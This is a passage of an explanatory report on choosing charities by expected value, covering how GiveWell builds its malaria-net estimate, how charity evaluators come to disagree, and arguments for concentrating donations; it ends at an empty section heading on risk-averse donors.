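# Choosing Charities by Expected Value, and Why the Calculators Disagree

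## What it means to choose a charity by calculation

A donor who chooses charities by expected value estimates how much good each option would do per dollar, allows for the chance that it fails, and gives to the option with the highest figure. Health economists have long ranked treatments in a similar way for governments. Since the late 2000s, a few organisations have done this for private donors, and the donations they guide have grown large. GiveWell, the best known of them, directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and estimates that the programmes it supported will save 86,000 lives.

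This report uses "calculator" to mean a person or organisation that ranks charities by expected value. Calculators all want to do as much good as they can with a given sum, but they disagree widely about how. One recommends malaria prevention, another recommends talking therapy for depression, and a third divides the money between the global poor, animals and the prevention of catastrophes.

### Expected value and the additional dollar

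The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A small example comes from Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation*, a guide by an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. A gift of $1,000 to Charity A has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The same gift to Charity B has a 30% chance of saving ten lives, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If lives saved are all that matters, then:

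- Charity A: (0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.1 × 0) = 3 lives
- Charity B: (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 4 lives

Charity B has the higher expected value, even though half of all gifts to it achieve nothing. If the two outcomes are independent, a single gift to A will save more lives than a single gift to B 45% of the time and fewer 42% of the time, with ties making up the rest. But B saves more lives when it succeeds, and this advantage shows up over many gifts. After a hundred independent gifts to each charity, B would be ahead about 98% of the time. Founders Pledge defends expected value on these grounds, since it makes many recommendations and wants the highest possible total. This defence suits a large funder better than a household that gives once.

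A cost-effectiveness estimate is the expected good done by an additional sum of money, divided by that sum. For Charity B it is four lives per $1,000, or $250 a life. (These numbers are invented; saving a life in a real programme costs thousands of dollars.) Evaluators account for doubt about the evidence in the same way. If a charity seems to save two lives per $1,000 but the evaluator is only 50% confident that it works at all, the estimate falls to one life per $1,000.

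An additional dollar can do more or less good than the average dollar a charity spends. Suppose a charity spends $500,000 a year on offices, vehicles and managers, and another $500,000 on 100,000 courses of treatment at $5 each. The average cost is $10 per course, but if the same managers can handle more patients, a new donation buys courses at $5. The average therefore makes the charity look half as good as it is for a new donor. A donor who judged it by overhead, the share of income that a charity spends on running itself, would probably have dismissed it. The average can also make a charity look better than it is for a new donor. Once the charity has covered the districts that are easy to reach, the next course may cost $20, and if it already has more money than it can spend, the next dollar buys nothing. Founders Pledge thinks charities with more money than they can spend are much more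 common than donors imagine, especially among famous charities, so it tends to avoid charities that are unusually good at fundraising.

The estimate also has to compare the world with the gift to the world without it. If a government would have bought the same medicine anyway, the donor has in effect given money to the government, and the gift does as much good as the government does with the money it saved.

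This work would be wasted if charities were about equally good. To show why they might not be, Founders Pledge imagines 1,000 charities that each save between one and 100 lives and cost between $1,000 and $100,000, with both figures spread evenly and no link between them. On those assumptions, the middle charity saves about one life per $1,000 and the charity ranked tenth saves about 27. The gap depends on the assumption that cost and results are unrelated, but Founders Pledge also cites data on health programmes in poor countries, where the best options are more than twenty times as cost-effective as the worst.

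### Careful giving and giving by formula

A donor can accept everything so far and still doubt that they should decide by formula. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, defended that doubt in 2013 in GiveWell's *Passive vs. rational vs. quantified*, using the example of buying a printer.

A passive buyer takes the first printer that comes up in a search. Passive giving means supporting whichever charity telephones, or the one for which a friend is raising money, and Karnofsky thought that most people choose charities like this. A rational buyer, in his sense, tries to make the best choice that the available information allows. She draws up a list, sets speed, print quality and size side by side in a document, reads reviews, asks friends, and then decides with all of it in view but without committing to a formula. A quantified buyer first picks one measure for everything, such as the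 net present value in dollars of owning each printer. He then puts a dollar figure on the time he would save by not walking to a copy shop, on the hours he would lose to repairs and on the desk space, adds it all up and buys the printer with the highest score. Karnofsky compared this to giving purely by DALYs averted per dollar. (A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.)

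Karnofsky had two main objections to the quantified approach. Converting every consideration into one unit takes a great deal of guesswork, which can obscure solid information. Someone buying a printer, for example, knows for certain that it is large but can only guess what the space is worth. A single equation is also fragile, because one wrong or missing number can reverse the answer even if the rest of the analysis is sound. Karnofsky still valued cost-effectiveness estimates, mostly because they force people to state their assumptions. He thought a formula was almost certainly the best method wherever someone could estimate all its inputs precisely, but he did not think charity was such a case.

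The readers who replied did not accept every point. One of them, whom Karnofsky addressed as Tiago, wrote that an estimate can be quantified without being precise. Options often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so a rough calculation can be very useful even if it is badly off. His example was the economist Michael Clemens's estimate that open borders would double world output. If any other cause came close to that, a donor would want to know, however rough the figures. Karnofsky answered that he had never equated quantification with precision, and that the imprecision was what worried him. He was happy to use rough calculations as one tool among several.

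The two positions are closer than they look. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three can still distinguish a charity that saves 27 lives per $1,000 from one that saves a single life, though it cannot distinguish Charity A from Charity B. Cases in which a huge figure rests on guesses are harder, and one came up in the same discussion. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, estimated that spending $500 million would bring the defeat of ageing forward by five years and save 200 million people, at a cost of $2.50 each. By Tiago's reasoning this deserves attention, since even after a thousandfold error it would be as cost-effective as malaria nets. Karnofsky replied that an estimate that is both very rough and very optimistic should hardly change anyone's opinion, and that past a certain point a more spectacular figure should count against it.

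Carl Shulman, a researcher, had a different objection. Karnofsky's procedure leaves the final judgment to intuition, but studies suggest that people do better when they feed their intuitive judgments into a formula. He cited forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence agency, in which weighted combinations of forecasts beat individual forecasters by wide margins. Karnofsky thought the comparison inexact, because those formulas pool the judgments of many people, while a donor has to combine her own beliefs about different things. He granted that a formula often beats intuition when there are enough past results to calibrate it, but charity evaluators had no such record. GiveWell had scored its top charities on its main criteria, but the only way he could see to test a set of weights was to check whether the result matched what GiveWell already believed, which is circular.

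That seems to be the crux, and the printer example somewhat obscures it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out in the same exchange that people easily find out whether a printer works but seldom find out whether a charity does. He suggested the quality of teaching at one's college as a fairer comparison, and asked why someone making a calculation could not also collect reviews and consult friends before producing a figure. Karnofsky said he had deliberately picked a case in which the quantified approach looks plainly worse to show that the approaches differ, not to refute the quantified approach.

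Donors often confuse the question of whether to choose carefully with the question of whether to choose by one formula. Nobody in the exchange doubted that donors should choose carefully. The lack of feedback is a problem both for using one formula and for relying on intuition, because donors can't calibrate the formula or correct their intuitions without it.

### The calculators and the money that follows them

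In practice, the main calculators fall between Karnofsky's rational donor and his quantified donor. GiveWell, which looks for programmes that save or improve lives in poor countries, has moved some way towards the formula since 2013. It now expresses a programme's value as a multiple of a benchmark based on the value of giving cash to poor households, and it sets its threshold at the level above which it expects to be able to fund every programme.

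Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, by which time it had helped Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Its main partner is their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much additional money could achieve. It formally estimates cost-effectiveness for much of its work on health and economic growth, but relies more on judgment where results are hard to measure, as with preventing bioterrorism. It is not fully independent of GiveWell, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be. GiveWell (2017) discloses that Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, that Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and that GiveWell's chief executive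 sits on Coefficient Giving's.

According to *What is HLI?*, the philosopher Michael Plant founded the third calculator, the Happier Lives Institute, in 2019. It ranks charities by the happiness they create, counted in WELLBYs (wellbeing-adjusted life years). One WELLBY is a one-point rise on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. The institute estimates that a WELLBY costs $25 through StrongMinds, which treats depression, and $9 through Pure Earth, which works against toxic pollution. But it rates StrongMinds a "Top Charity" and Pure Earth only a "Promising" one, because it also considers the strength of the evidence, which is thinner for Pure Earth.

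Rethink Priorities is a research organisation founded in 2018 that works on animals, global catastrophic risks, and health and poverty (Rethink Priorities, *About us*). In May 2026 it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds in all three areas (Rethink Priorities, 2026). It also released the Donor Compass, a short quiz that runs a donor's own assumptions through the same model.

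Funding guided by such estimates grew sharply in 2026. Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, then raised this to $1 billion in July. On 30 November, it announced another $3.5 billion in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for its malaria work over 2027 and 2028. That brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. GiveWell is beginning the malaria expansion with an initial $55 million for African countries, in partnership with the Global Fund (2026), the largest international funder of malaria programmes.

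A funder that starts with its best options has to accept weaker ones as it spends more. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it expects to allow about $90 million of grants that it might otherwise not have made that year. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from roughly 2,000 to 1,000. A score of 1,000 means that a dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or that $100 saves a year of healthy life.

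Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) estimates that a bar of 1,000 on its own scale is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's. If that is right, the weakest grant that GiveWell would accept, at 6, does about a third more good per dollar than the weakest that Coefficient Giving would accept. Moving money from Coefficient Giving's weakest grants to GiveWell's would then do more good with the same money until the two bars meet. Coefficient Giving named this as its most important reason for choosing GiveWell when it decided to spend more. The conversion only works if both organizations can say how much a year of healthy life counts relative to a rise in income.

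### Where two calculators can part

Two calculators who have the same goal can disagree in four places. Charities A and B can illustrate three of them, and the other requires a third charity.

Calculators can differ about the facts. If one puts B's chance of saving ten lives at 15% instead of 30%, B's expected value falls from 4 lives to 2.5, which is lower than A's.

They can differ about values, meaning how much one good outcome is worth relative to another. Suppose A saves young children and B saves adults, and one calculator counts a child's life as worth one and a half adult lives. A then scores 4.5 against B's 4, even though the evidence is the same.

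They can differ about whose welfare counts. If a third charity, C, spends its $1,000 on getting hens out of cages, someone who gives animals no weight will score it at zero, but someone who gives a hen even a small fraction of a person's weight may rank it above both A and B, provided the money reaches enough hens. The same problem arises on a larger scale with people who do not exist yet.

Finally, they can differ about the decision rule, which turns probabilities and values into a choice. Two donors may accept every number in the original example, yet one may choose B for its higher expected value and the other A for its 90% chance of saving at least two people. Professionals disagree about this too. Alexander Berger and Otis Reid of Coefficient Giving both supported the increase for GiveWell, but Berger saw some extra value in balancing Coefficient Giving's riskier grants with safer, better-evidenced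 ones. Reid thought the comparison of bars had already captured that value.

The Donor Compass model makes the same choices explicit. The simplest case in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* is a donor with $10 million who is certain of a single worldview, cares about all humans, including those in the far future, gives animals no weight and is neutral about risk. The donor has to make all of these choices before the model can recommend anything.

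Better evidence can narrow disagreements about facts, but no trial can establish how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life, whether a hen's welfare matters morally, or how much a donor should dislike the risk of achieving nothing. Whether everyone who calculates carefully can reach the same recommendation therefore depends on how much of their current disagreement is about facts. If they cannot, donors still have to decide where to give, and whether the disagreement is a reason to distrust the method.

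## How an estimate is built: malaria nets

Evidence can settle disagreements between calculators only to the extent that their estimates rest on it. Malaria nets are a favourable case because researchers have tested them in many randomised trials. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, reports that an insecticide-treated net costs about $6 to provide, and that GiveWell's grants for nets from 2022 to 2024 cost an average of $5,500 for each life they are expected to save.

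Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* (2009), which GiveWell (2017) quotes, shows why those two figures are so far apart. The charity Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 net saves a life. The economist Jeffrey Sachs accounted for the fact that most children who get a net would have survived without one, and estimated that 100 nets save one child a year for five years, which comes to $200 a life. Singer pointed out that Sachs had still not accounted for nets that nobody uses.

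GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the example of a $1 million grant for Uganda to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys nets for national campaigns. It estimates that the grant has 15.5 times the value of giving the money to poor households as cash. In the same month GiveWell published a shorter table of the same estimate, with a final figure of 18 times cash.

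### From a million dollars to deaths averted

Getting a net to a household in Uganda costs about $4.25, not counting government staff time. GiveWell assumes that people use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each one in use, and that 17% of those people are under five, the age group that malaria kills most often. Dividing $4.25 by all three numbers gives about $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net, so $1 million covers about 45,000 children.

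Campaigns usually hand out nets every three years, but the nets tear, go missing and lose their insecticide. GiveWell used 11 field studies to compare the durability of one common brand with that of the nets in the original trials, and estimated that the brand gives 2.27 years of full protection. It lowers this to about 2.0 years because some of the nets that AMF buys are less durable and some households throw away old nets that still work. The grant therefore buys about 89,000 years of protection for young children.

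The next input is a young child's risk of dying because of malaria without a net. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates deaths by cause for every country, estimated that malaria directly killed 0.24% of children under five in Uganda each year. Malaria also weakens children who then die of something else, so GiveWell adds 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct one, which raises the rate to 0.41%. That rate includes children who already slept under nets, about 70% of the total. GiveWell adjusts for the protection those nets gave and estimates a rate of 0.64% for a child without one.

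The estimate of the nets' effect comes from a Cochrane review by Pryce and colleagues (2018). In five trials, malaria cases fell by 45% among people who were offered nets. Only about 70% of them used the nets, so the reduction among users must have been about 64%. GiveWell lowers that figure by 11% because mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide, then by 5% for possible flaws in the trials and another 5% for differences between the trials and today's campaigns, which leaves a reduction of 51%. GiveWell assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion as cases.

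Multiplying 89,000 by 0.64% and by 51% gives about 290 child deaths averted, or 294 with GiveWell's unrounded figures. That is one for every $3,400.

### From deaths to a multiple of cash

GiveWell's unit of value is a doubling of one person's consumption for one year. It counts averting a young child's death as 116 units and averting an older person's death as 73. These weights are value judgements, based partly on a survey of people similar to those its programmes reach.

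Nets also protect older children and adults. For every ten young children who die of malaria in Uganda, about three older people do, and GiveWell guesses that nets protect older people 80% as well as they protect young children.

The third benefit is higher income in later life. Studies of malaria eradication in the United States and India found that men who grew up after it earned or spent more as adults. GiveWell discounts this evidence heavily because it is weak, and assumes that each case of malaria averted in childhood raises adult income by 0.6%, or 0.0086 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The gain lasts 40 years but starts ten years from now, so at a discount rate of 4% a year it is worth about 13.4 undiscounted years. GiveWell then doubles it because earners share their income with their households. The result is 0.23 units for each case averted.

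The grant's benefits add up as follows:

- Young children: 294 deaths × 116 = 34,100 units
- Older people: 70 deaths × 73, or about 5,200 units
- Later income: 80,000 cases × 0.23, or about 18,500 units
- Total: about 57,800 units

GiveWell then adds 38% for effects that it does not model in detail, such as savings on treatment. It takes off 4% for risks in how the charity runs the programme, 0.19% for the government staff time that the campaign uses, and 32% for money that other funders would have supplied. That leaves about 52,000 units. GiveWell's final figure of 15.5 times cash implies that $1 million in cash is worth about 3,350 units. Dividing the 34,100 units for young children by that value gives about 10, which matches the 10 times cash that GiveWell reports at that stage.

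The table below compares the two versions. "Measured" means that someone observed the quantity, "modelled" that it was calculated from partial data, and "judged" that GiveWell's staff chose the number. Most inputs combine these, so the last column shows what matters most for each.

| Input | Short table | Full report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child under a net | $22 | $22.15 | Measured, with judged corrections |
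| Young children covered | 65,838 | about 45,000 | Follows from the cost |
| Years of effective cover | 2.0 | 2.0 | Modelled from field studies |
| Yearly malaria deaths without a net | 0.6% | 0.64% | Modelled; indirect deaths judged |
| Reduction in deaths from using a net | 51% | 51% | Measured in trials, with judged corrections |
| Value of a young child's death averted | not listed | 116 units | Judged |
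| Added for older people | 15% | 15% | Modelled; strength of protection judged |
| Added for later income | 71% | 54% | Judged, from historical studies |
| Other benefits and harms | +38% | +38% | Judged |
| Charity-level risks | −4% | −4% | Judged |
| Displaced funding | −33% | −32% | Judged |
| Multiple of cash | 18 | 15.5 | |

Randomised trials supply one of these inputs directly, and even that one needs several corrections before it applies to Uganda today.

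### Why the short table gives 18

The short table appears in GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Its figure of 65,838 children does not follow from a cost of $22 a child, since $1 million divided by 65,838 is about $15. According to a footnote, GiveWell copied part of the table from a model it had not yet published, and the final figures might differ slightly.

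Recomputing the estimate with $22 a child, the same value for cash, 116 units for a child's death and the table's other inputs gives 16 or 17 times cash, depending on whether the death rate is 0.60% or 0.64%. The result reaches 18 only if several inputs are close to their rounding limits, for example $21.50 a child, just under 2.05 years of cover and a death rate just under 0.65%. With 65,838 children, the result is 23 to 25, so the 18 is almost certainly based on about 45,000 children.

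The stray figure probably counts the children whom the nets would reach before allowing for the share who used nets in the trials. Seventy per cent of 65,838 is about 46,000, or $22 each. Most of the remaining gap between 17 and the final 15.5 comes from later income, which made up 71% of the value of averting young children's deaths in the draft and 54% in the finished model.

### Why errors multiply

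A 50% error in one input changes a product by 50%, but it changes a sum of ten equal items by only 5%. Errors in the same direction also compound in a product, so if four inputs are each 20% too high, the result is more than twice what it should be. In 2011 GiveWell checked a published estimate for deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms, and found errors that had made it wrong by a factor of about 100.

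The short table gives a low and a high value for almost every input. GiveWell's staff set these by judging how uncertain each input is, so that the true value has about an even chance of lying between them. Using every low value at once gives about 1.6 times cash, and using every high value gives about 68. GiveWell instead runs a simulation that draws each input at random from its distribution many times, so a low draw for one input is often combined with a high draw for another. The middle half of the simulated results runs from 7 to 27 times cash.

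That range covers only uncertainty in the model's inputs, not the possibility that GiveWell has modeled the wrong things. It is also too narrow if the staff's estimates of several inputs are biased in the same direction, and they suspect that at least one is biased. The model assumes that 5% to 10% of people would get a net elsewhere without a campaign, as in the control groups of the old trials. GiveWell thinks 20% is more likely, which would cut the result by about 10%, but it had not yet changed the model.

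Uncertainty about the death rate affects the estimate most. Across GiveWell's range of 0.3% to 0.9% a year, the Ugandan result goes from 8 to 21 times cash. Better records of why children die could narrow that range. Uncertainty about the adjustment for displaced funding has almost as large an effect, and data would do less to reduce it.

### Money that other funders would have given

If GiveWell does not pay for a net campaign, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative might. GiveWell puts the chance that others would replace its funding at 20% to 60%, depending on the country, and reduces its estimates by 15% to 40% to account for this. The reductions are smaller than the chances, presumably because the money other funders save when GiveWell pays still does some good.

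The estimate for the Ugandan grant depends heavily on the allowance for displaced funding. With the 32% reduction, the grant comes out at 15.5 times cash. If the price and effectiveness of the nets stay the same, a 58% reduction, the pessimistic end of GiveWell's range, lowers that to about 10, and a 14% reduction, the optimistic end, raises it to about 20. With no reduction, it would be about 23.

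Nobody can observe what other funders would have done. GiveWell could check whether someone else stepped in to fund the campaigns it declined, but as of 2023 it had not done this systematically. Two analysts who agreed about every trial could therefore still differ by a factor of two on this point.

*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes GiveWell's largest grant so far, $276 million towards 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell counts only 46 million of them as additional, because it expects that without the grant the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Global Fund will spend the same sum on delivery alone. The grant comes to $3 for each net it buys and $6 for each net that people would not otherwise have received. GiveWell also worries that it will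 now supply about two thirds of the money for the country's net campaigns, and that other funders may cut back in response.

These figures leave out another kind of displacement that individual donors face. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of someone who sends $50 to a vitamin A charity that GiveWell was going to fund fully. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next-best option, so the gift may in effect pay for nets.

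### The value of cash

A multiple of cash also depends on what cash is worth. The benchmark comes from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends poor households in five African countries about $1,000 by mobile phone, with no conditions. GiveWell uses this benchmark partly because GiveDirectly could spend very large sums this way, which sets a minimum that other programmes should beat.

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) raised the estimated value of these transfers to between 2.6 times the old figure, in Kenya, and 3.8 times, in Malawi, with Uganda at 2.8 times. Benefits to neighbours who received nothing made up the largest part of the Ugandan increase, raising the estimate from 1.0 to 1.8 times the old figure. The rest came from fewer child deaths, poorer recipients than GiveWell had assumed, gains that fade more slowly, and some smaller benefits.

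The evidence on neighbours is mixed. Egger and colleagues (2022) studied transfers to 10,500 households in western Kenya and found that each dollar produced $2.50 of economic activity, with almost no inflation. Four other studies of GiveDirectly's programme found no benefit to neighbours or a slight loss. GiveWell estimated the benefit to neighbours at 60% to 70% of the recipients' own gain. Some experts it consulted thought this too low, and others thought it too high.

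The same team's preliminary results implied that transfers cut deaths among young children by 46%. GiveWell halved this figure because the effect was surprisingly large and had no clear explanation. Even at the full 46%, saving a life this way would cost about $100,000, because GiveDirectly gives $1,000 to each household whether or not it has a child at risk.

GiveWell kept its benchmark at the old value while it considered what to do, so "15.5 times cash" means 15.5 times as good as cash was estimated to be before 2024. Against the newer estimate for Uganda, the same nets are about 5.5 times as good as cash. The ranking of other programmes does not change, because every multiple shrinks by the same factor, but the gap between nets and GiveDirectly is much smaller.

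The smaller gap may undervalue nets. A reader named Jonas pointed out under the announcement that GiveWell now credits cash with benefits to neighbours, but not health programmes, although people who survive and earn more also spend more. Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that she expected smaller effects from health programmes, because cash reaches a whole village at about the same time, while the income gains from better health are small and scattered. GiveWell planned to ask outside experts. The answer could affect about a third of the value of the Ugandan grant, the part that comes from later income.

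GiveWell was still using the old benchmark in 2026. Its *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) puts GiveDirectly's main programme at 3 to 4 times that benchmark, below the 6 times GiveWell requires.

### What the newest model changes

The estimate for the 2026 Congo grant is about 16 times the benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. The bottom of that range is below GiveWell's threshold of 6. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. That is less than the $5,500 average for recent grants, mainly because malaria kills so many children in the Congo. GiveWell puts the death rate among unprotected young children there at 0.88% a year, compared with 0.64% in the Ugandan model.

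Other inputs lowered the estimate. GiveWell now adds 0.57 indirect deaths for each direct one in the Congo, where the 2023 model used 0.75 everywhere, and this alone lowers the estimated malaria deaths by about 10%. It also found that only about half of the nets there are still in good condition after 18 months. Two years earlier, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns in DRC (June 2024)* put a $41 million grant for nets in the same country at about 11 times cash. The newer grant covers more provinces and later years, so the rise from 11 to 16 reflects different campaigns as well as different inputs.

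The bigger change is in how much of the estimate GiveWell has checked. GiveWell acknowledged "significant ITN research debt", meaning unanswered questions that could change its model, in *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria* (2025), which explains a $96 million grant made in December 2024. For the 2026 grant, it checked whether earlier campaigns in the Congo had worked. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes the method. Provinces hold their campaigns at different times, so nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border can differ in how recently they received nets. Using a national survey from 2023 and 2024, GiveWell compared such households and found fewer malaria infections and child deaths where nets had arrived more recently. The reductions were broadly in line with its predictions.

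The survey also helped estimate how long nets last. More than 80% of children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, about 50% did two years later, and the predicted share after three years was about 20%. Because of this decline, GiveWell offered to pay for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. An independent researcher has since repeated the analysis, and GiveWell was still reviewing the results in August 2026.

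The death rate is harder to check. Three sources put the share of Congolese children who die before age five at 6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%, and GiveWell averaged them. It attributes 56% of those deaths to malaria, directly or indirectly. Researchers who examined tissue from children who died in Sierra Leone, where malaria is similarly common, found that malaria contributed to 43% of the deaths.

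## Why maximise expected value, and whether to give to one charity

The middle half of GiveWell's simulated results for nets in Uganda runs from 7 to 27 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. To compare nets with another programme, a donor has to reduce a range like that to one figure. Calculators use the probability-weighted average, but a donor could instead use the worst plausible result or the chance of doing any good. These rules can lead to different choices of charity from the same estimates, so using the average needs to be justified.

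### Many gifts and single gifts

The most familiar defence, which Founders Pledge gives, is that results average out in the long run. Giving What We Can's *Using expected value when donating to charity* (2022) makes the stronger claim that people who keep choosing by expected value will, given enough time, do better than with any other approach. Its example is a $1 million grant with a 1% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths, which has the same expected value as a grant that prevents 500 deaths for certain.

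It can take a very large number of grants before choosing the higher expected value reliably does better. Suppose success would prevent 60,000 deaths, so the risky grant has the higher expected value, 600 deaths prevented against 500. A single risky grant still has a 99% chance of doing worse than the certain 500. After 100 independent grants, the risky funder has about a 63% chance of being ahead, and after 1,000 grants only about 67%. It takes about 10,000 grants, or $10 billion, to raise that chance to 95%.

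A household that gives once might still appeal to the long run, because its gift is one of millions. If all donors maximise expected value, they will almost certainly do more good in total, provided their gifts succeed or fail independently. That condition does not hold when a million donors back the same uncertain charity, because all their gifts depend on whether that charity works.

### What the theorem proves

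Another defence does not rely on repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** She can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
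- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is and however someone has weighted the coin.

Such a person ranks gambles as if she had given every outcome a number, its utility, and preferred gambles with higher expected utility. In outline, the proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any other outcome is as good to her as a gamble with some chance of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise. That chance is the outcome's utility. By independence, she can replace each outcome in a gamble with its equivalent gamble and like the result just as much. Every gamble then reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, which equals its expected utility, and she prefers the higher chance.

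The theorem does not show that saving ten lives has twice the utility of saving five. In the introduction's example, Charity A has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 40% chance of saving five, and Charity B has a 30% chance of saving ten and a 20% chance of saving five. A donor might think that saving five lives for certain is as good as a 71% chance of saving ten, and that saving two is as good as a 45% chance of saving ten. Her expected utility would then be (0.5 × 0.45) + (0.4 × 0.71) = 0.51 for A and 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.71) = 0.44 for B. She would prefer A, although B saves more lives on average, and she would still meet all four conditions.

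Philosophers disagree about what to make of this, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains. Some think there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, apart from anyone's attitude to gambles. The principle that we should maximise expected value is then a substantive claim, which the donor above rejects. Others think "how much better" gets a clear meaning only from a ranking of gambles. On that view the donor does maximise expected value, but ten lives are worth less than twice as much as five on her scale. On either view, anyone who calculates expected value by adding up lives needs a further argument that saving ten lives is twice as good as saving five.

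The donor's utilities above are the square roots of the lives her gift saves, scaled so that ten lives count as 1. Suppose she instead takes the square root of all the lives that everyone's efforts save in a year, say one million. Five more lives raise that square root from 1,000 by 0.0025, and ten more raise it by 0.005, almost exactly twice as much, because the curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. She now prefers B. A donor who dislikes risk to the total amount of good should therefore still maximise expected lives with a small gift, unless the gift does most of its good when the world is going badly. The conclusion changes if she cares about the lives that her own gift saves.

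### Why a small donor should pick one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg, in *Giving your all* (1997), used the same point about size to argue that people who care only about the recipients should give everything to one charity. Suppose a donor sends $100 to CARE, an aid agency, and plans to send her next $100 to the American Cancer Society. If a stranger had just sent CARE $100, she would still have sent her first $100 there. Her own gift meets no more of CARE's needs than the stranger's would have, so it gives her no more reason to switch charities.

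The online post *On not diversifying charity* gives an example in which a large charity has $10 million and saves one life per $1,000, while a small one has $5 million and saves 0.9 lives per $1,000. A donor with $100 saves 0.1 lives in expectation if she gives it all to the large charity, and 0.095 if she splits it equally. Returns usually fall as a charity grows, but her gift is too small for that to matter. If returns fall in inverse proportion to a charity's funds, the large charity would have to receive another $1.1 million before the next dollar did as much good at the small one. Her $100 lowers its return by about a thousandth of 1%, so she should split her gift only if the two charities' returns were already that close. *The one charity theorem* proves the general case. For small sums, any smooth curve of good done against money given is nearly a straight line, so the donor does best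 by giving all her money to the charity with the steepest line.

Doubt about the charities does not change this, because the estimates should already include it. If there is a 20% chance that the large charity is a fraud, its expected return falls to 0.8 lives per $1,000, and the donor should give everything to the small one.

People commonly split small amounts among several causes, although only someone both extremely rich and extremely generous could turn the world's most important cause into the second most important (Econlib, 2008). In an experiment by Clair Null, 200 real donors divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several development charities with similar missions. Most gave to more than one of the development charities, even when gifts to some were matched at a higher rate than gifts to others. As a result, the charities lost matching funds worth 25% of the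 gifts. Null attributes about two thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the pleasure of giving, and the rest to dislike of risk.

In *On giving to charity*, the journalist Felix Salmon objected that Landsburg assumes donors have a fixed budget for charity, which Salmon thought was true of nobody he knew. This is a fair point about behaviour, since someone who sponsors a friend's charity run may use money she would otherwise have spent on dinner, in which case her main charity loses nothing. But the objection doesn't apply to concentrating money that a donor has already set aside for doing the most good.

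The argument fails in several situations. Brian Tomasik points out that a large gift to a small charity can use up its best opportunities, so after the first $100,000 the next dollar may do more elsewhere. He also recommends trying many new charities to learn which work, provided the donor will act on the results. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds that a donor who picks one charity at a time may still give to several over the years, as new evidence changes her mind. Charities can also depend on each other, for example when one diagnoses a disease and another treats it.

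Donors who all follow the same advice can also act like one large donor, a problem that *Diversity In Giving* (2011) credits to a friend of its author. Suppose 10,000 people read the same ranking and each give $1,000 to the large charity above. Together they add $10 million and push its return far below the small charity's. They would do the most good by giving about $7.2 million to the large charity and $2.8 million to the small one. Each donor could split their gift in that proportion, or choose at random with a 72% chance of picking the large charity. An evaluator that updates its recommendations as money arrives has much the same effect.

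In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), the philosopher James Snowden accepts that some reasons of this kind to split are sound, but argues that the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-makers and not to typical individuals. In an earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…* (2015), he allowed that playing safe in the short term might help a donor stay motivated. That reason concerns the donor's psychology, and it still implies that splitting does less good today.

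### Donors who avoid risk

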